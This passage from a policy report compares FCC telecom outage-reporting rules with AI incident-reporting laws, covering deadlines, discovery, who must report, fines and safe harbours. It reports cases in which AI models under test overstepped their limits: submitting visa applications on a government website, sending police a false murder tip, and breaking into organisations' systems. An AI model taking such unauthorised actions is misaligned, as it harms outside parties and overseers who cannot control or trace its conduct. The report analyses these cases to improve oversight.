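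The sums also assume that the detector makes no mistakes and never changes. If a developer improves its detector, the count may jump or fall for that reason alone. A reporting rule should require the developer to run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks to measure the difference.

### Alarms that use complaints

An alarm can also use reports from the people affected, which helps when the provider cannot see the harm. Dai and colleagues, in their study of mortgages and vaccines, compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of all the people who used the system. If a group makes up 10 percent of applicants and 25 percent of complainants, it is over-represented by a factor of 2.5. Their test updates this comparison with every new report and raises an alarm once the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It uses stricter limits because it checks many groups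 many times.

The researchers tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database that accepts them from patients, doctors and manufacturers. The test took the reports in order of arrival and picked out men aged 18 to 29 from among 29 groups after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and the degree of over-representation required. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February 2021 and the latest on 20 April. The test needed few reports, but the researchers knew which illness to look for because doctors had already noticed cases.

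The test also depends on who complains. Young men might be over-represented because they are harmed more often or because they report harm more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on how much more readily one group reports than the average, though the data cannot show whether this assumption holds. If no group reports harm more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 must face at least 1.4 times the average risk (1.75 / 1.25).

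For mortgages, the test again found groups that were already known to suffer discrimination, but the researchers had to model which applicants would complain, and real applicants may not suspect discrimination. The method also finds large groups sooner than small ones when both are harmed equally, so it would be slowest to protect small minorities.

### Methods from public health

Epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage. They studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, and 296 involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) between March 2017 and September 2025.

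They first corrected the counts for the delay between an incident and its appearance in the database, which averaged 170 days for self-driving cars. Where they could, they divided the counts by a measure of how much people used the technology. For deepfakes, they also adjusted for public attention, using Google search data. Finally, they assigned each month to one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents through rapid expansion to a harm that is rare and under control.

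Data on self-driving cars provided a check on the results. California requires companies that test the cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. From January 2019, the news-based database never recorded more than four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match, and no lag of up to six months produced a significant correlation. The phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance.

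The comparison is not quite fair, because the database was never meant to list minor collisions. But it is still strong evidence against setting AI policy by counting news stories, since self-driving cars are visible, closely watched and newsworthy, and coverage of biased decisions or gradual psychological harm is probably worse.

For deepfakes there was no official record to check against. Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The result held when they varied their model's settings. They consider it sound enough to inform policy, which seems too generous. Bookmarks show programmers' interest in a tool, not how many fakes people make with it, so the result could be wrong even though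 it held under different settings.

They recommend that a panel of experts, rather than a formula, make the decision by weighing the statistics alongside what it knows about the technology. They illustrate this by reading the self-driving reports themselves and picking out events such as the arrival and withdrawal of the company Cruise in California. But they already knew how events had turned out, so the exercise does not show that a panel would recognise a turning point at the time.

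Their data are also a reason for caution about simple alarms. The variance in both sets of incidents was 12 to 14 times the average, but the factory formula assumes the two are equal. With a variance 12 times the average, the limit for an expected 10 cases would be about 43 instead of 19.5, and a doubled rate would usually pass unnoticed. A random sample of conversations would probably vary less, because news reports come in bursts after a famous case. Even so, a developer should measure the variation before setting a limit.

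A rate report also needs a measure of use, such as miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly level while the number per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline was too uncertain to rule out chance. Without the mileage, nobody could have assessed whether the cars were becoming safer. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is the number of conversations, which usually only the company that runs it knows. A law on rate reporting would therefore have to require companies to disclose how many conversations they had checked, as well as how many harmful ones they had found.

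## How fast to report, and in how many stages

A regulator can seldom get a report that is both early and complete. In 2004 the FCC proposed requiring companies to file their whole initial report within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage. After the vast majority of comments opposed this, the FCC split the report into three filings with separate deadlines.

### The three filings

The FCC calls the notification, due within 120 minutes, "bare-bones", and its main use is to let the agency contact the company if it needs to. The company must submit the fuller initial report in good faith within 72 hours, but only the final report, due within 30 days, requires a formal attestation. By then the company should also be able to explain the causes, which helps the FCC's analysts more than its emergency staff.

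Companies understandably resisted the original plan, because two hours into a failure the engineers who could describe it are usually busy repairing it, and much of what they write down may be wrong. With three deadlines, the FCC can learn of an outage while it is still going on without holding the company to its first guesses.

NORS works the same way. According to the FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System User Manual* (2021), the initial and final reports have the same fields, so a company updates one record as it learns more. The company can withdraw the filing at either of the first two stages and ask the FCC to reopen a report later. The system also lists overdue reports and final reports due within five days.

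These deadlines still apply to wireline, mobile, cable and satellite companies, although the manual gives the middle one as three calendar days instead of 72 hours. Internet telephony companies file only twice and have more time for the first notice. They must notify the FCC within 240 minutes if an outage potentially affects a 911 facility, and within 24 hours if it is reportable for another reason. Their final report is due within 30 days, like everyone else's.

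The shortest deadline is for warning 911 centres. A company that delivers emergency calls to a centre must alert it within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that affects the centre, and give the name, telephone number and email address of someone who can answer questions. It must pass on further important information as it becomes available, with the first update due within two hours of the first contact. The deadline for alerting the centre falls well before the one for notifying the FCC, which makes sense because the centre can tell the public to dial another number.

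### Reporting during disasters

A hurricane may cause hundreds of failures in a day, and a separate set of filings on each would do little to help rescue workers. When the FCC activates its Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS) for an area, companies there report the state of their equipment once a day, often by 10 a.m. Eastern time. They list, for example, how many cell sites are down in each county, whether the cause is damage or lack of electricity, and how many sites are running on backup power. Officials can then see which sites are likely to fail next. These daily reports replace NORS filings if companies submit them on time.

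The FCC created DIRS as a voluntary system in 2007 and made it mandatory for cable, mobile, wireline and internet telephony companies from 20 February 2025. Companies also had to file a closing report with estimated repair dates within 24 hours after an activation ended. ATIS asked for 72 hours and for a promise that the FCC would not hold companies to those estimates. It also asked what happens to an outage that begins at 11:30 if the FCC activates DIRS at noon.

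In August 2025 the FCC clarified when the exemption from NORS applies, to reduce the number of filings. It also proposed to drop the closing report, replace ten worksheets with one form, and excuse companies that only resell service on other companies' networks. Its May 2026 order simplified the system but kept the ordinary NORS deadlines for the less severe disasters that companies report through DIRS Lite.

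No AI law has a similar arrangement. One could be useful if, say, criminals were using many copies of a stolen model at once. Officials would then learn more from a daily report on where the copies were running than from a separate report on each attack.

### The AI deadlines

California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be the Office, which may not receive its own report until two weeks later. According to the text in AGORA, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

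Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm. Providers must report as soon as they establish that their system caused, or probably caused, a serious incident, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

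The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to the FCC's three stages. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

| Rules | First report due | Later reports | What starts the clock |
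|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, most networks | 120 minutes | 3 days and 30 days | Discovering a reportable outage |
| FCC, internet telephony | 240 minutes for 911 facilities, otherwise 24 hours | 30 days | Discovering the outage |
| FCC, warning to a 911 centre | 30 minutes | First update within 2 hours of first contact | Discovering an outage that affects the centre |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional amendment | Discovering a critical safety incident, or discovering the danger |
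| New York | 72 hours | – | Learning of a critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report if the first was incomplete | Becoming aware of a serious incident |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every 4 weeks, then 60 days after resolution | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

### What it means to discover an AI incident

All these deadlines run from when a company learns something, not from when the event happens. For telephone companies the difference is usually small, because they learn of a large failure within minutes from alarms and angry customers. They then only have to work out whether it has reached the threshold.

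An AI developer may have to learn several facts before its reporting period begins, and it can learn them months apart. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and the developer notices on 10 March. Someone uses the model to injure a person in September, and the developer learns of the injury on 1 December. Under California's law, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only because it led to the injury, so the report is due on 16 December, more than nine months after the developer noticed the theft. Under the code of practice, the report would have been due on 15 March.

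Disputes about cause can also delay a report. If a chatbot user dies by suicide, the company may hear of the death immediately but spend months arguing about whether the chatbot contributed to it. Article 73 handles this fairly well, since its outer time limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider can file before finishing its investigation. But until someone has connected the death with the chatbot, the provider can still argue that it knew of a death but not of a "serious incident".

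### Twenty visa applications

In 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filled in and submitted 20 US visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October.

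Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the next day, describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and said it had notified every agency involved. White House officials gave the date of discovery, saying Anthropic had told them about incidents it "discovered in late September". This is their summary of the company's account, but it is consistent with the exact date known for a similar case.

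On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a police page asking for witnesses, and the model wrote as if it were a witness. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

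An earlier incident took even longer to find. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The search missed some records of tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across the missed records in August, while gathering material for the testing organisation METR, and found a fourth break-in from January.

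| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 4 to 5 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 4 to 8 weeks |

The affected organisations did not raise the alarm either. Two of the three whose break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July had not previously detected them, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Philadelphia police department's email system had marked the notice of the tip as spam. An incomplete visa application probably looks much like one from a careless human applicant.

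None of this conduct was clearly reportable under California's law, because nobody died or was injured. If the visa applications had been reportable, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline for all of them, including the one from May. The law limits how long a developer may wait to report an incident after discovering it, but sets no limit on how long the developer may take to discover it.

### Deadlines cannot make up for late detection

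Philadelphia's police waited 81 days to hear about the false tip, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. A legal deadline would have counted from the discovery, so a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the wait by six days and a two-hour deadline by nine. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities nevertheless criticised the company for taking two months to report. They were counting from the event, which is natural for the people affected.

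Lawmakers could instead count the reporting deadline from the incident itself, but a developer would then break the law if it looked honestly and missed the incident. A fairer rule would require developers to search their records at fixed intervals whenever a model has had internet access. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025 but did not begin its review until July 2026. It started with those tests and left tasks it considered less risky until last. A monthly search, if it caught the false tip, would have done so by mid-August.

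The law would also have to specify which step in such a search counts as discovery. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. If every automatic flag had started a reporting deadline, the company would have owed regulators 9.2 million notifications. But a company can delay reporting for weeks if the deadline starts only when lawyers have agreed on what happened.

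A workable starting point lies between the two, when an employee or a final automated check confirms that the model did something reportable. For the visa applications, that would mean confirming that the model submitted the forms. The developer would not yet need to know why the model did it or whether anyone was harmed. Automated checks should count because otherwise a company that let AI handle all its monitoring might never discover anything in the legal sense.

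### A short notification or one report at 15 days

Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. But according to the police, the company found the tip on 28 September and shut down the test responsible the same day. It therefore knew enough that day to write an FCC-style notification giving the date, the website, the AI model involved and a person to call. Its explanation that Claude was apparently only producing example content, and tends to persist until it finishes a task, could have come later.

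When a law requires only one report, companies have a reason to hold back simple facts until they can explain them. California's rule has this weakness. It gives companies fifteen days to report, which is a long time to wait for a basic warning but often too short to find out why a model misbehaved, and the state has no right to a second report once the company finds the cause. A short notification followed by fuller reports would suit AI better, even though the first filing would contain little.

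The FCC's two-hour limit would be too short for most AI incidents. It exists because people may be unable to call an ambulance during an outage, but learning within two hours about a form that a model submitted in May would help little. New York's 72 hours is a reasonable limit for the first notice of an event that is over. If a model is still active on someone else's computers, the developer should have to report within hours, as telephone companies do. California's 24-hour rule would cover this case only if someone's life or physical safety were at risk.

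Companies should notify the people affected by an AI incident at least as soon as they notify the state, as telecom providers do with 911 centres. California's reporting rules do not require this. Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, but White House officials later demanded immediate disclosure from all AI companies, which suggests that they did not want to leave that decision to the companies.

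Diffuse harm fits this schedule less well, so developers could report its rate on fixed dates instead. If the rate crossed an agreed limit between those dates, the developer would notify the regulator within a few days of the crossing and use the following weeks to check whether users were really worse off or its detector had changed.

### What false alarms would cost

Faster notifications will include more mistakes. The FCC accepts this, and withdrawing a report is a routine option in NORS. The FCC estimates that all three filings on one outage cost $160 in total. AI reports would probably cost more, because lawyers and researchers would need to check even a short notice. Suppose a developer files 100 notifications a year, spends ten hours on each at $150 an hour, and withdraws 90. The withdrawn notices would cost it $135,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue,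 California's threshold for a "large" frontier developer. If five developers did the same and officials spent two hours on each of the 500 notices, the regulator would need about half of one employee's time.

The bigger danger is that companies would avoid filing early. If a mistaken notice could lead to a fine or be used as an admission in court, cautious lawyers would advise waiting for certainty, and the short deadline would achieve little. The law should therefore protect notifications made in good faith and, like the FCC, require formal attestation only for the final report. False alarms also waste the time of the organisations that receive warnings, since their staff may search for an intruder who was never there. A notice should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it only suspects.

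Regulators should keep withdrawn notices and the reasons for withdrawing them. A company that never withdraws one may be waiting too long to file. If every company withdraws most of its notices, the definition of a reportable event is probably too vague.

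## Who must report, and what makes them do it

A reporting deadline only works if companies file, and telecom offers good evidence that they may not unless compelled. The FCC spent four years seeking voluntary outage reports from mobile, satellite and other providers before it made reporting compulsory in 2004.

### The voluntary trials

The trials ran between 1999 and 2003 under the FCC's industry advisory council. The participating carriers designed the procedure, which kept their reports confidential. In the later trial, the organisers asked 28 companies to report any outages each month or state that they had had none. The FCC found that an average of 17.5 companies, or 63 percent, did so. Participation reached 23 companies in the third quarter of 2003 and fell to 19.3 in the fourth.

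Even these figures overstate what the trial achieved. A company counted as participating if it simply reported no outages, and most reports of real outages left critical fields blank. The eCommerce & Telecommunications User Group, which represented business customers, called the trial a failure. Companies did not have to say whether an outage involved mobile or satellite service, so nobody could judge how reliable either was.

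In 2004 the carriers offered the FCC a replacement, the Industry-Led Outage Reporting Initiative. The standards body ATIS listed 53 participants in the initiative and two related committees. The FCC excluded manufacturers, research firms, government agencies and trade associations from that count, which left 33 telecom providers, compared with 4,748 interstate carriers in total. ATIS did not say which of the 33, if any, had filed a report. The FCC had received none of the initiative's reports, although several companies told it that it was already receiving them. When an FCC staff member tried to attend a meeting, the group asked that person to leave.

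The comparison of 33 with 4,748 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts a small rural carrier the same as a national one, and the 33 may well have served a large share of all customers. The trial with 28 companies is stronger evidence. The organisers had approached each company directly, and the industry had good reason to make the trial succeed, since the likely alternative was compulsory reporting.

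### The free-rider argument

New York City and two associations representing local governments argued that voluntary reporting has a "free rider" problem, and the FCC agreed. Each company can benefit from other companies' reports without filing any of its own. Suppose a report costs $160 to file, as the FCC estimated, and contains a lesson worth $10 to each of 100 companies. The lesson is worth $1,000 to the industry, but the company that files spends $160 to get $10 back, so each company is better off leaving the reporting to others.

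The city and its allies said that companies also stay silent to avoid bad publicity. That motive should have been weak in the trials because the reports were confidential, but participation was poor. The cost and effort of reporting were apparently enough to put companies off.

Mobile carriers replied that competition already gave them a strong incentive to analyse outages, because dissatisfied customers could leave. T-Mobile argued that having several separate networks was the best protection for the public. AT&T wanted to make the existing wireline reports voluntary as well. Competition gives a company a reason to study and fix its own failures, but no reason to share what it learns with its rivals. That sharing was missing in 1991, when key staff at Bell Atlantic did not know about Pacific Bell's earlier failure.

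The Department of Homeland Security was willing to accept a voluntary system if every carrier made an "absolute commitment" to it. The FCC had asked how such a commitment would last through a change of management, but received no useful answer.

Getting companies to report is easier in AI than in telecom in some ways and harder in others. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a government could realistically persuade all of them to take part. Several have also published embarrassing accounts of what their models did, though no law clearly required it. However, developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. An AI developer can also keep quiet about an incident more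 easily than a telephone company can, because the only clear record of a model's break-in may be in the developer's own logs.

The events of 2026 also show that much of a report's value goes to other companies. Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. OpenAI's competitors learned what to look for from an incident that mostly embarrassed OpenAI.

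### Who must report in telecom

The Part 4 rules do not exempt small companies. The size test applies to the outage, so a small provider has the same duty as a large one but rarely has anything to report. Networks that an organisation runs only for itself are exempt.

The duty also covers third parties that maintain or run parts of a provider's network, such as the suppliers of signalling systems. Otherwise a telephone company could decline to report a failure because it happened in a supplier's equipment, and the supplier could decline because it had no telephone customers.

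A telephone company that fails to report risks a fine of roughly $250,000 for each violation, or for each day a violation continues, up to about $2.5 million for a single continuing failure. The FCC can obtain more through a settlement that covers many violations. In July 2024 the cable company Charter Communications agreed to pay $15 million. It admitted that it had failed to notify more than 1,000 emergency call centres of an outage in February 2023 and had missed the FCC's deadlines for hundreds of outages caused by planned maintenance.

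The $15 million settlement was far more than Charter could have saved by not filing. At the FCC's estimate of $160 an outage, full reports on 500 outages would have cost $80,000. Still, the settlement hardly threatened Charter's business, since the company takes in that much in less than three hours.

### Who must report under the AI laws

California applies two tests. Under the first, a company that meets the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer. The total includes any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) by the company itself. Under the second, a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large" frontier developer and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

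The fines in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. A start-up with plenty of investment and little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, lose control of it and fail to report it without facing a penalty under SB 53.

New York's amended law uses the same computing and revenue figures but has higher fines for repeated violations. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must report incidents involving those models if the models pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

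| Rules | Who must report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's Part 4 rules | Telephone and paging providers of any size, and third parties that run parts of their networks | About $250,000 per violation or day, up to about $2.5 million for a continuing failure |
| California | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
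| New York | Developers that meet the same computing test and whose models have a link to the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's. Companies that provide high-risk systems and breach their main duties also face EU fines of up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, though national authorities impose those.

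California's fine is too small to influence a large developer by itself. The $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined, and a developer about to sell shares or release a model could lose far more from a damaging disclosure. Its lawyers may still advise reporting because breaking the law brings other risks, including a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and the state is relying on those risks much more than on the fine.

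### What falls outside the AI laws

Suppose a small software firm builds a scheduling agent on an open-weight model, a hospital runs the agent on its own computers, and the agent cancels urgent operations. Neither the firm nor the hospital trained a frontier model, so neither has to report under the state laws, however badly patients are hurt. The model's developer may be a frontier developer, but it can't see what happens on the hospital's computers.

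Matias and Zhang argue in an October 2026 memo on New York's law that this gap is growing. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to run in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, an attack for which no developer would have logs.

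They conclude that a threshold based on training computation cannot account for agents. They think a better test would consider how autonomously a system acts, where it is used and which tools it can control. They also want incident reporting to cover every company that builds, adapts or runs a model. The FCC did something similar when it extended its rules to signalling suppliers.

Their proposed test would describe risk better than a count of computing operations, but it would be harder to apply. A developer can calculate how much computing it used, whereas two companies could easily disagree about how autonomous their agents are. The FCC's approach avoids this problem by testing the size of the event instead of the size or type of company. An AI law could likewise require a report from whoever operates a system that gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, regardless of who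 trained the model. Most small companies would never have to file, but they would need a way to notice what their agents had done, which could cost much more than filing a report.

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. The hospital would therefore have to report what it knew if its scheduling agent counted as high-risk. Many agents will not, and the EU has postponed this duty until at least December 2027.

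Matias and Zhang also warn that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. Cheaper filing would help with the free-rider problem, since it reduces the one cost that every reporting company bears, but it would do little to persuade a company that mainly worries about what the report would reveal.

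### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main voluntary channel between AI developers. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information, and the first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists what they may share:

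- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting past their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, including hacking and the ability to act autonomously

Companies that receive the information may use it only for safety and security. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says they led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures for how much each company shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six contribute or some mostly read what the others send. The FCC had the same difficulty with the carriers' initiative in 2004. The six companies do not include SpaceX's AI division or any Chinese developer, although the Forum hopes to expand.

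The Frontier Model Forum sharply distinguishes this exchange from reporting to a government. It argues that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report, and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and early warnings. It also wants legal definitions of an incident to be narrow enough for companies to apply consistently.

The argument about sharing is convincing, because an engineer who has to consult a lawyer before describing a new attack to a competitor will probably describe fewer of them. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to file, and its position would leave governments without reports on events like the Hugging Face breach if they counted as near misses. A reasonable compromise would be that sharing information neither creates nor removes a duty to report. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the developer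 should have to tell the regulator, even if it has already told the Forum.

### The White House's demand

The federal government moved towards compulsory reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications. On 9 October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, stated that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not specify consequences for companies that failed to comply.

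The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the charter started a 120-day work period that would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of designing a process for developers to notify federal officials of breaches and other incidents. The next day, the federal standards body NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency jointly published practices that help developers prepare for incidents during AI training and deal with them. These practices are voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

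Within a week, the government had called disclosure an obligation but issued only voluntary guidance. When the task force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported that the members had discussed possible approaches but had not adopted a rule.

The Justice Department seems unlikely to fill the gap. In guidance issued on 3 December, it said that it would prosecute AI misconduct under existing law but would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors could pursue a company for a crime committed with the help of its model, but that is not a general penalty for failing to report.

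The White House may have more influence over releases. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A developer waiting for approval has a strong reason to keep officials informed. This pressure can work faster than a fine, but it depends on the officials in charge and has little effect on a company with nothing to release. The FCC's rules, by contrast, apply to every provider all the time, and a company can read in advance exactly what it must file.

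### Protecting companies that report early

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. An example with invented figures shows the case for one. Suppose a developer finds that its model has broken into another company, and expects this to cost $20 million in penalties and lost business if it becomes known. The developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that outsiders will find out.

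Suppose an AI company would lose $20 million by reporting an incident and has a 10 percent chance of being caught if it doesn't report. Its expected loss from staying silent is 10 percent of the combined $20 million and fine for not reporting. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, that comes to $2.1 million. The fine would have to exceed $180 million before reporting became cheaper.

| Change to the rules | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper than silence |
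|---|---|
| None | Over $180 million |
| A safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $4 million | Over $20 million |
| Better detection raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent | Over $20 million |
| Both | None |

Many companies would report anyway, since they do not decide whether to obey the law by arithmetic alone. But the example shows why raising fines is an inefficient way to increase reporting when few incidents come to light. Outside audits and searches of test logs, which make it riskier to hide an incident, work best alongside a safe harbour, which reduces the penalties for reporting one.

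American aviation has used a safe harbour for decades. Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. If a pilot unintentionally broke a rule and files a report within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, though it can still formally find that the pilot broke the rule. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the past five years cannot use it.

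The White House's task force has recommended a looser approach, in which federal agencies would give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. It also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports these recommendations in its summary of a newsletter from a Washington research institute.

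Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and the Reuters report on the meeting of 12 November mentions operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says instead that regulators should not crack down on AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. The first reading is more likely because it fits the discussion Reuters described a few days earlier. Leniency for the affected companies is also the better policy. A year's leniency for an AI developer whose model hacked someone else could remove much of its reason to prevent the next attack, whereas a bank hacked because of its weak defences has mostly harmed itself.

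The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about digital threats with one another or the government. EconoTimes reports that the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. If it does, companies would have less legal protection for sharing information at a time when the White House is asking them to share more.

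A safe harbour should protect AI developers' reports without shielding the conduct they describe. A regulator could agree not to use a prompt notice as an admission and to reduce the fine for an accidental breach, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. A developer that waited until a journalist called would get neither concession. The safe harbour would matter more if Congress made developers liable for harm to outsiders. One draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would hold them responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Such liability would encourage caution but also make honest reporting more expensive.

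### Compulsory and voluntary reporting together

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They did not examine telecom. Eight of the nine industries had reporting systems beyond independent databases like those that now collect AI incidents.

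Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the two aims need opposite designs. People describe their mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, while a system meant to punish has to compel reports and identify who was responsible. They suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning from incidents, modelled on aviation's, and another that lets the public report harm and prompt an audit.

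The FCC's system is a partial exception because it compels companies to report outages but has mainly used the reports to find weaknesses and help the industry write voluntary practices. A telephone company therefore has less to fear from filing a report than from failing to file one. AI regulators could aim for the same balance, though it would be hard to maintain after a disaster, when the public would want someone punished.

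Aviation also provides the best evidence that voluntary reporting can work. In the United States, reporting a collision between an aircraft and a bird or other animal is voluntary, yet one study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had already filed.

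Two features of these collisions probably explain the difference from the telecom trials. Hitting a bird is seldom anyone's fault, so a pilot loses little by reporting it. Several parties may also know about a collision, including the pilot, airline, airport and control tower, and any of them can report it. In a breakout from an AI laboratory, by contrast, the company that holds the evidence is also the one that could be blamed.

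For AI, voluntary reporting is therefore most promising for events that don't embarrass any one organisation, such as a new way of tricking many companies' models, and for harms that users or doctors can see themselves. California and New York already accept reports from the public. Wei and Heim note that aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and that the US medicines regulator has one main system with different forms for different people. An AI regulator could similarly offer separate forms for hospitals, researchers and the companies that run agents.

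Compulsory reporting is most needed when only the developer knows what happened and it has something to lose by disclosing it. Examples include breakouts, stolen model weights, and a developer's internal measurements of how often its chatbot reinforces delusions, which outsiders cannot reproduce without access to the conversations.

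## Who may read the reports

How candidly a company reports may depend on who else can read its reports. From 1992 to 2004, anyone could read telephone companies' outage reports, and the FCC considered this one of the system's strengths. The FCC made the reports confidential in 2004, and California has since done the same for reports of AI incidents.

### Twelve years of public reports

While the reports were public, a telephone company's engineers could look up how a rival's network had failed, and so could the manufacturer of the equipment involved. The FCC called this a significant benefit in its February 2004 proposal. Businesses, universities and government offices that ran their own networks also learned from the reports. The FCC had considered the dangers of making the reports public in 1992 and dismissed the fear of helping saboteurs as unsupported.

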